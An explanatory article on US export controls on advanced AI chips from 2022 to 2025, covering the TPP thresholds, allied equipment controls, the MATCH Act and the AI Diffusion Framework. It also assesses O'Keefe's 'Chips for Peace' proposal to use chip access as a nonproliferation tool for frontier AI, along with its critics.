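# Export controls on advanced AI chips as a nonproliferation instrument for frontier AI

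## AI chips and the US export rules of 2022 to 2024

US export controls on advanced AI chips require a government licence to ship the most powerful AI processors to China and some other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first of these rules on October 7, 2022 and has revised them several times since. They cover the chips, their memory, and the machines that make both. Their official aim is to keep American technology out of China's weapons and surveillance programmes. Some writers, including Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law and AI, see a wider use for such rules in the nonproliferation of frontier AI. Nonproliferation is policy to stop a dangerous capability from spreading to more states or groups, and frontier AI means general-purpose systems that are among the most capable at a given time.

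### Why frontier AI needs so many chips

An AI model is a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, which training adjusts repeatedly as the model processes text. By a common estimate, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large model of 2024, has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which required roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The H100, the leading chip at the time from the American firm Nvidia, can do almost 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, but reaches perhaps 40% of that on a job this big. One H100 would have needed about 3,000 years. Meta used up to 16,000 of them, which cuts the computing time to a little over two months. Developers have since trained larger models.

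Frontier AI models need more than fast arithmetic. They are too large to fit on one chip, so thousands of chips must keep passing partial results to each other, and slow links or slow memory leave the chips idle. Designers therefore place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the processor. A regulator can limit compute, the computing power for training and running AI, by setting a threshold for arithmetic speed, for the links between chips or for memory, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has now tried all three.

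Very few firms can supply advanced AI chips or the memory and equipment needed to make them. Nvidia designs most of the chips but has no factories, so TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures them. Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM): SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Chip factories also depend on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns. It also leads in older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, where it competes with the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. Tokyo Electron of Japan and three American companies (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) supply much of the equipment that coats, etches and inspects the wafers. O'Keefe's proposal relies on this concentration, but the suppliers are spread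 across a handful of allied countries, and only some are American.

### How an export control works

The legal basis for the rules is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which made it US policy to restrict exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security. The act also names weapons of mass destruction and human rights as grounds for control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implements this policy through a list of controlled items. Each entry gives a technical description, a reason for control and the destinations it applies to. A company whose product fits the description must obtain an export licence, which permits shipment to a given place, buyer or use. BIS announces in advance how it will treat applications, and a "presumption of denial" is close to a ban. A separate register, the Entity List, names companies that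 need licences for goods others can buy freely.

US export controls reach chips made in foreign factories through the foreign direct product rule. The rule brings a foreign-made item under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product. For example, if a Chinese company designs a powerful AI chip and sends the design to TSMC in Taiwan, TSMC needs a US licence to deliver the chip because it would use American machines to make it, even though no American company is party to the deal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that each foreign direct product rule covers only a specific combination of items, destinations, users or uses.

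### October 2022: two thresholds, and two chips that met them

The October 2022 rule created an entry, 3A090, for advanced AI chips. It covered a chip only if the chip met both of two thresholds. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, had to be 4,800 or more, and it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Applications to send such chips to China faced a presumption of denial. The rule also controlled chipmaking equipment and required US persons, wherever they worked, to get a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips in China.

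The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) lists military planning, electronic warfare, the design and testing of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and mass surveillance as the uses the controls target. It treats AI as a tool of the Chinese army and police, and does not mention that an AI system might be dangerous in anyone's hands. The agency applied the licence requirement to the whole country rather than only to military buyers because, it explained, China works to remove the barriers between its civilian and defence industries, and an exporter often cannot tell which of the two an item will end up serving.

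The two-line test had an obvious weakness, because a chip could keep its full arithmetic speed and still be legal to sell if its links were slow enough. Nvidia's A100, the company's main AI chip before the H100, linked to other chips at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, the same processor with its links cut to 400. In 2023 it added the H800, a version of the H100 with links slower than the original's 900. Slower links can slow a large training run, but engineers can reduce the effect by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data.

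### October 2023: total processing performance

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replaced the old criteria with simpler ones. It dropped link speed and kept essentially the same arithmetic measure as in 2022, renamed total processing performance (TPP). TPP is trillions of operations per second multiplied by bit length. The formal definition counts multiply-and-add steps and doubles them, since each step is two operations.

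For the A100, Nvidia gives 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 312 × 16 = 4,992. On 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast, but 624 × 8 is again 4,992, so a maker gains nothing by quoting the speed at a lower precision. The H100, at 989 trillion, comes to about 15,800. (Nvidia's brochures often print figures twice as high, for a shortcut that skips zeros. The rule uses the lower ones.)

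TPP by itself would have left another way round, since a buyer could wire together many small chips that each stay under 4,800. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres. A chip for data centres now needs a licence if any of these holds:

- TPP of 4,800 or more
- TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density of at least 3.2
- TPP of 2,400 or more, with a density of at least 1.6

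The regulation splits these into a stricter and a more lenient tier, with the stricter one starting at a density of 5.92. The results for Nvidia's server chips follow.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion per second) | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | Licence under 2022 test | Licence under 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
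| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The A100 is just above the main threshold on every measure, which suggests that BIS set its thresholds around that chip. Nvidia designed the H20 in response to the 2023 rule. Its TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold and its density is about 10% below the 3.2 threshold, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The H20 does arithmetic at about 15% of the speed of an H100, but its memory delivers 4 terabytes per second against the H100's 3.35, and memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model for users. The 2023 test did not count memory speed. Whether Nvidia could keep selling the H20 in China became a separate dispute in 2025.

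The revision also extended the 2022 controls beyond China to several dozen more countries, partly to stop resale, though BIS promised a presumption of approval for most of them. Overseas branches of Chinese companies face the same presumption of denial as their head offices. Companies had complained that the 2022 rule gave them no time to prepare. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have allowed Chinese buyers to stockpile chips.

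### December 2024: memory and machines

By late 2024 Chinese firms, of which Huawei was the best known, were designing their own AI chips, which needed imported high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Bureau of Industry and Security gave this as its reason for adding memory to entry 3A090. The entry covers memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3, the type used in the H100, moves 819 gigabytes per second over somewhat more than 100 square millimetres, or around 7 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. The use of density is again meant to stop buyers from getting around the limit with a larger number of smaller parts.

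The December 2024 control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) applies only to HBM shipped separately. Once a manufacturer has packaged the memory with a processor, whether the chip needs a licence depends on the processor's total processing performance and performance density. The control therefore did not cover the HBM inside Nvidia's H20, though the same memory needed a licence when shipped on its own.

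The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also changed the definition of advanced memory production. The old definition was based on the width of the circuit features, but manufacturers could pack in far more memory without narrowing them by redesigning or stacking the cells, so a design change could get around the control, as it had with the A800. In the same package, BIS announced controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and 3 types of software, along with 140 additions to the Entity List. The package also lists warning signs for exporters. If a factory for older chips is physically connected to one for advanced chips, so that production can run across both, the exporter must treat the two as one.

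Besides military uses, the 2024 text also cites the risks that large AI models could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks. This is much closer to a nonproliferation argument than any of the reasons given in 2022, although the target was still China.

### The Dutch and Japanese part

If China could buy the chipmaking machines, it could in time make the chips itself. American firms do not make the lithography machines, so this half of the policy depends on the Dutch and Japanese governments. The Dutch government had withheld permission to export extreme ultraviolet machines since 2019. After talks with Washington in January 2023, both governments expanded their controls. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands began requiring them in September 2023 for ASML's more advanced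 immersion DUV machines, which print through a film of water to get finer lines. A year later it added two older models that the United States had already controlled on its own, and in 2025 it added some measuring and inspection equipment.

Neither government named China in its rules, adopted a presumption of denial, or copied the American restriction on what its citizens may do. The widest gap is in servicing, because these machines need frequent maintenance and spare parts, without which a factory's output would decline over time. Capstone's *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*, an analysis by a Washington consultancy, notes that the Biden administration pressed its allies on servicing but did not get them to align fully. American toolmakers resent this because they lose business that foreign competitors keep.

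The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) lengthened the list of controlled machines, but the agency found that Chinese factories of concern kept buying from suppliers outside the United States. In December 2024, it claimed authority over foreign-made equipment through two new foreign direct product rules. Nearly every chip factory in the world uses some American tool, so BIS told exporters to presume that any machine containing a chip falls within scope. But it exempted most shipments from a list of countries that includes the two that matter most, the Netherlands and Japan, reasoning that the listed countries' governments belong to the international export control regimes and have the authority to control the key machines themselves.

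The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would write into law controls that administrations have so far been able to change at will, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* An early draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), directed officials to seek countrywide equipment controls from allied suppliers, and a policy of denial for both sales and servicing at certain Chinese factories. Members introduced the bill in the House on April 2, 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on April 22, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

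The MATCH Act's best chance of becoming law is the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the act and two other chip bills to it. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed. Allies would get 150 days to align their controls. Negotiators softened the servicing terms, so ASML would need US permission to maintain restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban. None of this had become law as of December 4.

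The Dutch object strongly to the MATCH Act. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", and the EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, voiced serious concerns. Both statements come from People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). People's Daily Online is a Chinese party outlet with good reason to play up a quarrel between allies, but EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) also describes Dutch resistance. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing in late November that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls, but he did not argue that China should have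 the machines.

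## The argument for controlling AI chips as a nonproliferation measure

The American rules keep advanced chips from China regardless of what China does about AI safety. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes using the same control over supply to give chips only to states that regulate dangerous AI. O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, would make this part of an agreement among the United States, its allies and most other countries willing to accept the terms.

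### Chips for Peace

The name "Chips for Peace" recalls President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" address to the UN General Assembly on December 8, 1953. The United States led the world in nuclear technology, and Eisenhower offered to promote its peaceful uses while limiting the danger from weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, followed in 1957, and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) followed in 1968. O'Keefe thinks the United States and its allies have a comparable lead in AI and can offer a comparable bargain.

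Members would make three commitments. First, they would regulate frontier AI at home, under common standards that cover only catastrophic risks. Developers would test new models for dangerous capabilities before release. The agreement would exempt harmless models and require safeguards or, in some cases, tighter restrictions for dangerous ones. Second, members would share the benefits of AI, especially with poorer states, through cheap access to models, computing capacity, help with local adaptation or cash. Third, they would keep high-risk systems from non-members by controlling chip exports, protecting model weights from theft and perhaps building limits into the chips.

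The commitments to safety rules, a chip embargo and shared benefits depend on each other. Safety rules add expense and delay, so a country without them could attract developers who want to avoid them, unless it cannot get the chips. A chip embargo alone would look like a cartel of rich countries, but shared benefits give other countries a reason to join. The safety rules also make the embargo easier to defend, because members restrict their own developers too. Sharing is risky, however, because a state could collect chips and model weights and then leave. Access to a model in another member's data centre is safer in this respect, because the host can switch it off.

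O'Keefe does not expect governments to let an international regulator run their AI industries. A central body would publish standards, and each member would write them into its own law. The body's experts would carry out inspections, as the IAEA's do. Members would also assess each other, as they do under the Financial Action Task Force's standards against money laundering. Powerful members, chiefly the United States, would add intelligence, law enforcement and diplomacy. A state that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier AI hardware and software.

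O'Keefe's model for the export side is COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States and its allies kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. Today's coordination on chip controls could grow into a similar body, with procedures to restrain its strongest member. But COCOM is an odd model for an agreement that most states may join, since the Soviet Union could not have joined COCOM by meeting a safety standard.

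O'Keefe acknowledges several difficulties. Nuclear inspection took decades to develop, and nobody yet knows whether inspectors could check how a country uses its chips at a price members would accept. The plan works best if private companies build frontier AI and governments regulate them in good faith. A government that builds these systems for its own defence, or wants to protect a national champion, has reason to be lenient. Arms control bodies also tend to be underfunded.

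China may be the hardest problem. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies should be members, but writes that if China succeeds in making its own advanced chips, the agreement "would be seriously weakened unless China was admitted". By then, the threat to withhold chips would give China little reason to accept the terms.

### Five premises

O'Keefe does not number the steps of the argument, but it needs five premises:

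1. Frontier AI may cause catastrophes that cross borders.
2. Building it takes large numbers of advanced chips.
3. The United States and its allies can keep those chips from others.
4. Access to the chips depends on conditions that a state can meet.
5. The delay gained is worth its costs.

The policy depends on all five. If the harm stayed inside one country, other governments would have little justification for interfering. If no state could meet the conditions, the agreement would simply be an embargo.

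The evidence that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe has become stronger since O'Keefe wrote. In 2024 the best-known test was an exercise in which staff at RAND, a research organisation, used language models to plan a simulated biological attack. The models' answers were inaccurate, inconsistent or no better than what the planners could find online. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, quotes a later document in which OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Pathogens can spread across borders, so misuse alone would be enough to support the premise. O'Keefe adds the danger that people lose control of AI agents, and notes that nobody can guarantee current methods of control will work on agents smarter than humans. Toner takes both dangers seriously but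 rejects nonproliferation as the main answer to misuse.

### Two other versions

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) develops the conditional embargo in more detail. Its proposed Secure Chips Agreement copies Article III of the NPT, which bars members from exporting nuclear material to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. An International AI Agency would judge each country's regulation of frontier AI, and a country that failed could not import large quantities of the best chips. Members could reconsider the restriction if the country later complied.

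Belfield would start from the existing export controls and go in four phases:

- Sellers give each chip a unique ID and report transfers to a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin.
- A chain of custody makes the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip, and auditors make random checks.
- Manufacturers build security features into the chips, such as location verification.
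- Members withhold chips from countries outside the agency.

Belfield expects complaints of unfairness, particularly from large buyers without strong AI regulation, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The agreement could also antagonise China. Belfield answers that the present controls shut China out altogether, and the agreement would at least give it a way to regain access.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes tracking where advanced chips are to keep catastrophic AI away from terrorists and other malicious actors. It would treat the chips like fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. As Toner summarises the plan, governments and companies would also lock down model weights and build safeguards into models for the same purpose.

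Hendrycks and colleagues treat rivalry between great powers separately from nonproliferation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes their proposal as a form of deterrence, in which each power knows that rivals could attack its AI infrastructure if it tried to dominate them. Hendrycks told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the nonproliferation part is "not about restricting access to other superpowers", and that the United States might even want to coordinate with China on it.

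Whether the target is a state or a terrorist group affects how much chip controls can achieve. A state that wants to train its own frontier model needs thousands of chips in one place, which other governments have a fair chance of noticing. A terrorist group may need only a copy of someone else's model and a handful of chips.

### How far the nuclear analogy holds

Uranium enrichment and AI training both need scarce, expensive equipment in large installations. The AI supply chain is, if anything, more concentrated. Belfield counts 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (a club of nuclear exporters), compared with one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. Belfield and colleagues also estimate that state-of-the-art AI chips make up only about 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so export controls could target them without restricting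 ordinary computers.

Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, while most work on AI chips is harmless or useful. O'Keefe calls this difference the most glaring flaw in the comparison. A country without AI chips may give up economic growth and scientific research, while one without enriched uranium gives up little, so a chip agreement would have to offer its members much larger benefits than the nuclear treaty does. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) finds the same problem in American law, where controls designed for weapons often prove impractical for commercial products that also benefit society.

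Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University reject the nuclear analogy in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that AI has no equivalent of uranium, because other countries can eventually learn to make chips and better algorithms can partly replace them. They add that a single old atomic bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. If so, keeping a rival one generation behind gives some advantage in a military or economic contest, but it does much less to stop someone from making a pathogen with AI if the older model can already help them.

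A more serious difference is that AI models are easy to copy. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 AI chips, but a few chips can run it afterwards. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor even small clusters, and no state could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that it is far easier to prevent the training. Chip controls can help with that, but they do little about a model that someone has stolen or published, which is why O'Keefe and Hendrycks both want security for model weights as well.

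Nuclear history also gives some reason to doubt that China would join. In a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case, Hatz reports a comparison by Boudreaux and colleagues between the Baruch Plan and the NPT. The United States proposed the Baruch Plan after the Second World War. It would have given an international body a monopoly over dangerous nuclear work, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible only later, when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both gained from stopping further spread. An agreement that the United States and its allies design while China has fewer chips looks more like the Baruch Plan.

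### How much time a chip gap buys

Belfield assumes that frontier AI will keep needing more compute, and admits that the case for controlling chips becomes much weaker if algorithms improve significantly. Algorithms have been improving quickly. Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a country or group with fewer chips reaches that level later.

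Toner bases an objection on this, distinguishing two goals a government may have. One is to limit who can build the most capable systems of the day, which will keep needing huge clusters. The other is to keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, out of the wrong hands altogether. That ability may be very expensive at first, but often within a couple of years a good gaming computer can do what once took a world-class cluster. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would end up monitoring anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

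Before the NPT, people worried that nuclear weapons would become cheaper. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* quotes a forecast that the cost of acquiring them would fall by a factor of two to five. For AI, a fall of that size in a single year is near the low end of current estimates.

The delay is easy to calculate. Suppose a capability takes a certain amount of compute today, a restricted country has a tenth of that, and the requirement falls threefold a year. After one year the country is short by a factor of 3.3, and after two years by a factor of 1.1. It catches up after about 2.1 years. In general,

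delay in years = log(compute gap) ÷ log(yearly fall in the compute required)

| Yearly fall in compute required | Delay from a tenfold gap | Delay from a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |
| 50-fold | 0.6 years | 1.2 years |

A threefold fall a year is close to the older estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a halving time of 8.4 months across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, or 2.7-fold a year. That figure covers only pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), includes the later stages and makes a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. If that guess is right, a tenfold gap in compute amounts to a delay of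 one year.

The true rate could be far from tenfold. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", and the published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold when their error bars are included. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its high figure by tracking the model that reached each capability level with the least compute. At 60-fold per year, a tenfold gap would close in less than seven months.

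The formula also assumes that the restricted country's compute stays flat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. If a country started with a tenth of the compute needed to match today's frontier, and its compute grew that fast while the requirement fell threefold a year, it would get there in about ten months instead of 2.1 years. The frontier would have advanced by then, but a dangerous capability would still have spread. So the controls also have to slow the growth of the country's chip supply. Belfield thinks they can, because chips go out of date too quickly for anyone to rely on a stockpile.

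There is some evidence that a country short of chips would benefit less from new algorithms. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 may come from two innovations that help large training runs more than small ones. In one comparison from the paper, reproduced by Epoch AI, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. This effect would lengthen the delay caused by chip controls, but the researchers extrapolated to training runs at least 100,000 times larger than their experiments.

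Ho gives much of the credit to better data instead, which helps developers who are behind. One way to get better data is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the stronger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. A developer with few chips can do the same with a frontier model's outputs, if it can get them.

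People who only want to use a dangerous model care about the cost of running it, which is also falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Better algorithms account for about a threefold drop each year, and cheaper hardware and competition account for the rest.

### Whether the delay is worth having

Toner still sees a use for delay. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its general spread an "adaptation buffer", in which society can prepare. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and help power grid operators improve their security. When Toner presses supporters of nonproliferation, many turn out to want much the same thing, a year or two for defenders to prepare. The falling-cost objection is much weaker against their position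 because they only want to gain time. It remains a good objection to any plan meant to keep a capability from terrorists permanently.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have less faith in the buffer, estimating in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. They consider chip export controls a "modest intervention" but a poor way to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. In their view, a government serious about stopping that spread would have to restrict models that anyone can download, and then perhaps research and the movement of researchers. They would rather build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover, because a defence that relies on a single chokepoint can fail all at once if training suddenly gets cheaper.

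Barnett accepts much of the same evidence and wants more control. He argues that if compute limits can hold back AI for only a few months while algorithms improve, governments that want a longer pause will probably have to restrict some AI research too. Kapoor and Narayanan warn against this kind of escalation. Both positions imply that chip controls alone delay AI only briefly.

A short delay is useful if defenders use it to improve security, but one year is not long to do that for every hospital and power grid, and the export rules do not fund the work. Kapoor and Narayanan find the American government's record on resilience underwhelming. They consider Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives selected organisations a powerful model to help secure their software, important but insufficient.

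Toner concedes that adaptation may not help much against loss of control, because nobody has experience of machines more capable than people. Delaying a careless developer could then be very valuable, but only if the developers who keep their chips are more careful. A chip embargo alone would not require them to be, though O'Keefe's agreement would.

### Nonproliferation or competition with China

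The same chip ban can serve two different policies. Nonproliferation withholds a dangerous technology from anyone who will not meet safety terms, including friendly countries, and gives access to those who will. Great-power competition keeps one country ahead of a particular rival, however careful that rival is. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a country without access could get the chips by meeting safety terms.

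China could not qualify under the 2022 rule by taking any AI safety measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rule by China's military build-up and human rights abuses, and placed no requirements on American AI developers. In an announcement quoted in Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), the agency said it wanted to make it harder for China to buy or produce advanced chips with military uses. This is competition, although officially it concerns military power and surveillance more than commercial success.

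Later rules included some nonproliferation reasoning. In December 2024, the agency warned about non-experts and weapons of mass destruction, but it used the warning to support further controls on China. The Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which covered worldwide licensing of advanced chips and some model weights, went further. BIS's *Advanced compute resources* describes the framework's aim as "secure ecosystems for the responsible diffusion and use of AI", which is fairly close to O'Keefe's language.

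American politics helps explain the mixture of goals. Toner told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there has been "very little agreement on what the goal of these export controls is". Hostility to China was one of the few things people in Washington shared, so they could support a measure that hurt China without agreeing on its purpose. Cremean likewise finds that great-power competition with China shaped current US export policy.

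How the United States should treat China depends on the goal of the controls. If the goal is to prevent terrorism, China is a potential partner, and Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese experts on whether the two governments could coordinate against misuse. If the goal is to stay ahead of China, there is little reason to offer it chips on any terms. But then China would gain no chips by regulating its AI and would have a strong reason to build its own supply, which O'Keefe fears would seriously weaken Chips for Peace.

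## Who may buy the chips: the Diffusion Framework, its rescission and later deals

O'Keefe's agreement would make chips available to any state that met its terms. The United States had already struck a similar bargain with one company, G42 of the United Arab Emirates. The October 2023 rules required licences for chip sales to the Gulf, and G42 spent months negotiating for them. It gave up its investments in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner in exchange for access to Nvidia chips. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) reports that the Biden administration considered the deal an important achievement, but that negotiating deal by deal seemed too slow for the rest of the world.

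G42's case shows that a buyer will change its conduct to get chips. The administration's next step was to write general terms.

### Three groups of countries

In January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The framework, set out in the *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world and sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, could buy almost freely. China, Russia and some twenty other countries under US arms embargoes faced a presumption of denial. All other countries fell into a middle group that could buy limited quantities.

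The middle group ranged from Yemen to Israel, India, Switzerland and 19 members of NATO, including Poland and the Baltic states. The regulation set no test for joining the top group. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, Harithas (2025) suspects that a country unofficially had to be a friend of the United States and enforce export controls about as strictly as it does.

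A middle-group country could get chips by several routes. BIS set the limits in total processing performance (TPP). The table converts these limits into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power.

| Route into a middle-group country | Limit |
|---|---|
| Small orders, no licence needed | About 1,700 per buyer per year |
| Ordinary licences | About 50,000 per country for 2025 to 2027, or up to double if its government gave the US assurances |
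| National authorisation, for one company in one country | About 100,000 by the end of 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 |
| Universal authorisation, for companies based in the US or an allied country | 7% of the company's AI computing power in any one middle-group country, 25% in all of them together |

American companies with universal authorisation also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) notes that chips below the control thresholds, such as the H20, did not count towards a country's cap.

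Fifty thousand H100s is about three times the number Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. At 40% of their rated speed, they would perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months, and no model of the time had been trained with more than that. Harithas describes the aim as keeping the middle group at least a generation behind the frontier, but a country that put its whole allowance into one cluster could have matched the frontier of early 2025. The cap would have become more restrictive, because it was fixed until 2027 while the largest training runs kept growing.

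The small-order exception was a weak spot because thirty unrelated buyers, each ordering the maximum, would import more in one year than the country's cap allowed in three. BIS treated a parent company and its subsidiaries as one buyer and wanted notice of any shipment above roughly 200 H100s, but shell companies with different owners on paper could still have used the exception.

Larger purchases were subject to security requirements. An authorised operator had to meet a standard based on the one for the US government's most sensitive unclassified cloud data, with an outside audit every year. Server rooms could not have windows, and guards had to patrol around the clock unless perimeter sensors could trigger a response within 15 minutes. The operator had to vet its staff, report its chips twice a year, have no ties to Chinese military bodies, and remove advanced Chinese chips and networking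 gear from its supply chain. It also had to prevent uses such as unlawful surveillance. Applicants for national authorisation had to explain how they would prove that the chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

### Closed weights and open weights

The Framework also contained the first American export control on model weights. It applied to closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Exporting such weights required a licence, and recipients based outside the United States and the 18 allies faced a presumption of denial. The control also covered weights that foreign developers produced on US-controlled chips. Authorised operators needed permission from BIS to train such a model in a middle-group country or to rent chips to a middle-group company for that purpose. They could still let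 customers use a finished model over a network.

Anyone could publish weights without a licence. BIS would also not control a closed model if training it had taken less compute than would be needed to match the best published model, so the threshold for closed models would rise as open ones improved. The agency reasoned that an adversary would not bother to steal a closed model weaker than one it could download.

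That makes sense if the aim is to stay ahead of a rival, but it works less well against misuse. If a published model can help someone make a pathogen, the exemption leaves that model uncontrolled and also lifts controls on closed models of similar ability. Harithas also sees an unintended incentive for developers in the middle group to publish their weights, since they could then avoid the licence requirement.

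### What the Framework shared with Chips for Peace

The Framework included most of O'Keefe's third commitment, to keep high-risk systems from non-members, through chip controls, security for model weights, and technical checks on where chips are. It also set a higher cap for governments that gave assurances and much larger allowances for companies that secured their data centres. These rewards for cooperation are the closest US rules have come to the fourth premise, that access depends on conditions a state can meet.

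But those conditions had little to do with AI safety. Most of the Framework's terms were about keeping chips and model weights away from China. It did not require any country, including the United States, to regulate frontier AI or make developers test models for dangerous capabilities. A government with no AI law could have doubled its country's cap by giving Washington the right assurances. The Framework contained no commitment to share the benefits of AI, beyond letting other countries buy chips and use models. Other governments also had no say in the groups or the caps, which American agencies set and could change, whereas O'Keefe wants procedures that restrain the strongest member.

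### The dispute over the caps

Oracle called the Framework "by far history's worst government technology idea". Nvidia called it misguided and said it would restrict technology already found in gaming PCs. Nvidia's objection about gaming PCs is weak because the regulation kept a licence exception outside the embargoed countries for chips not designed or marketed for data centres.

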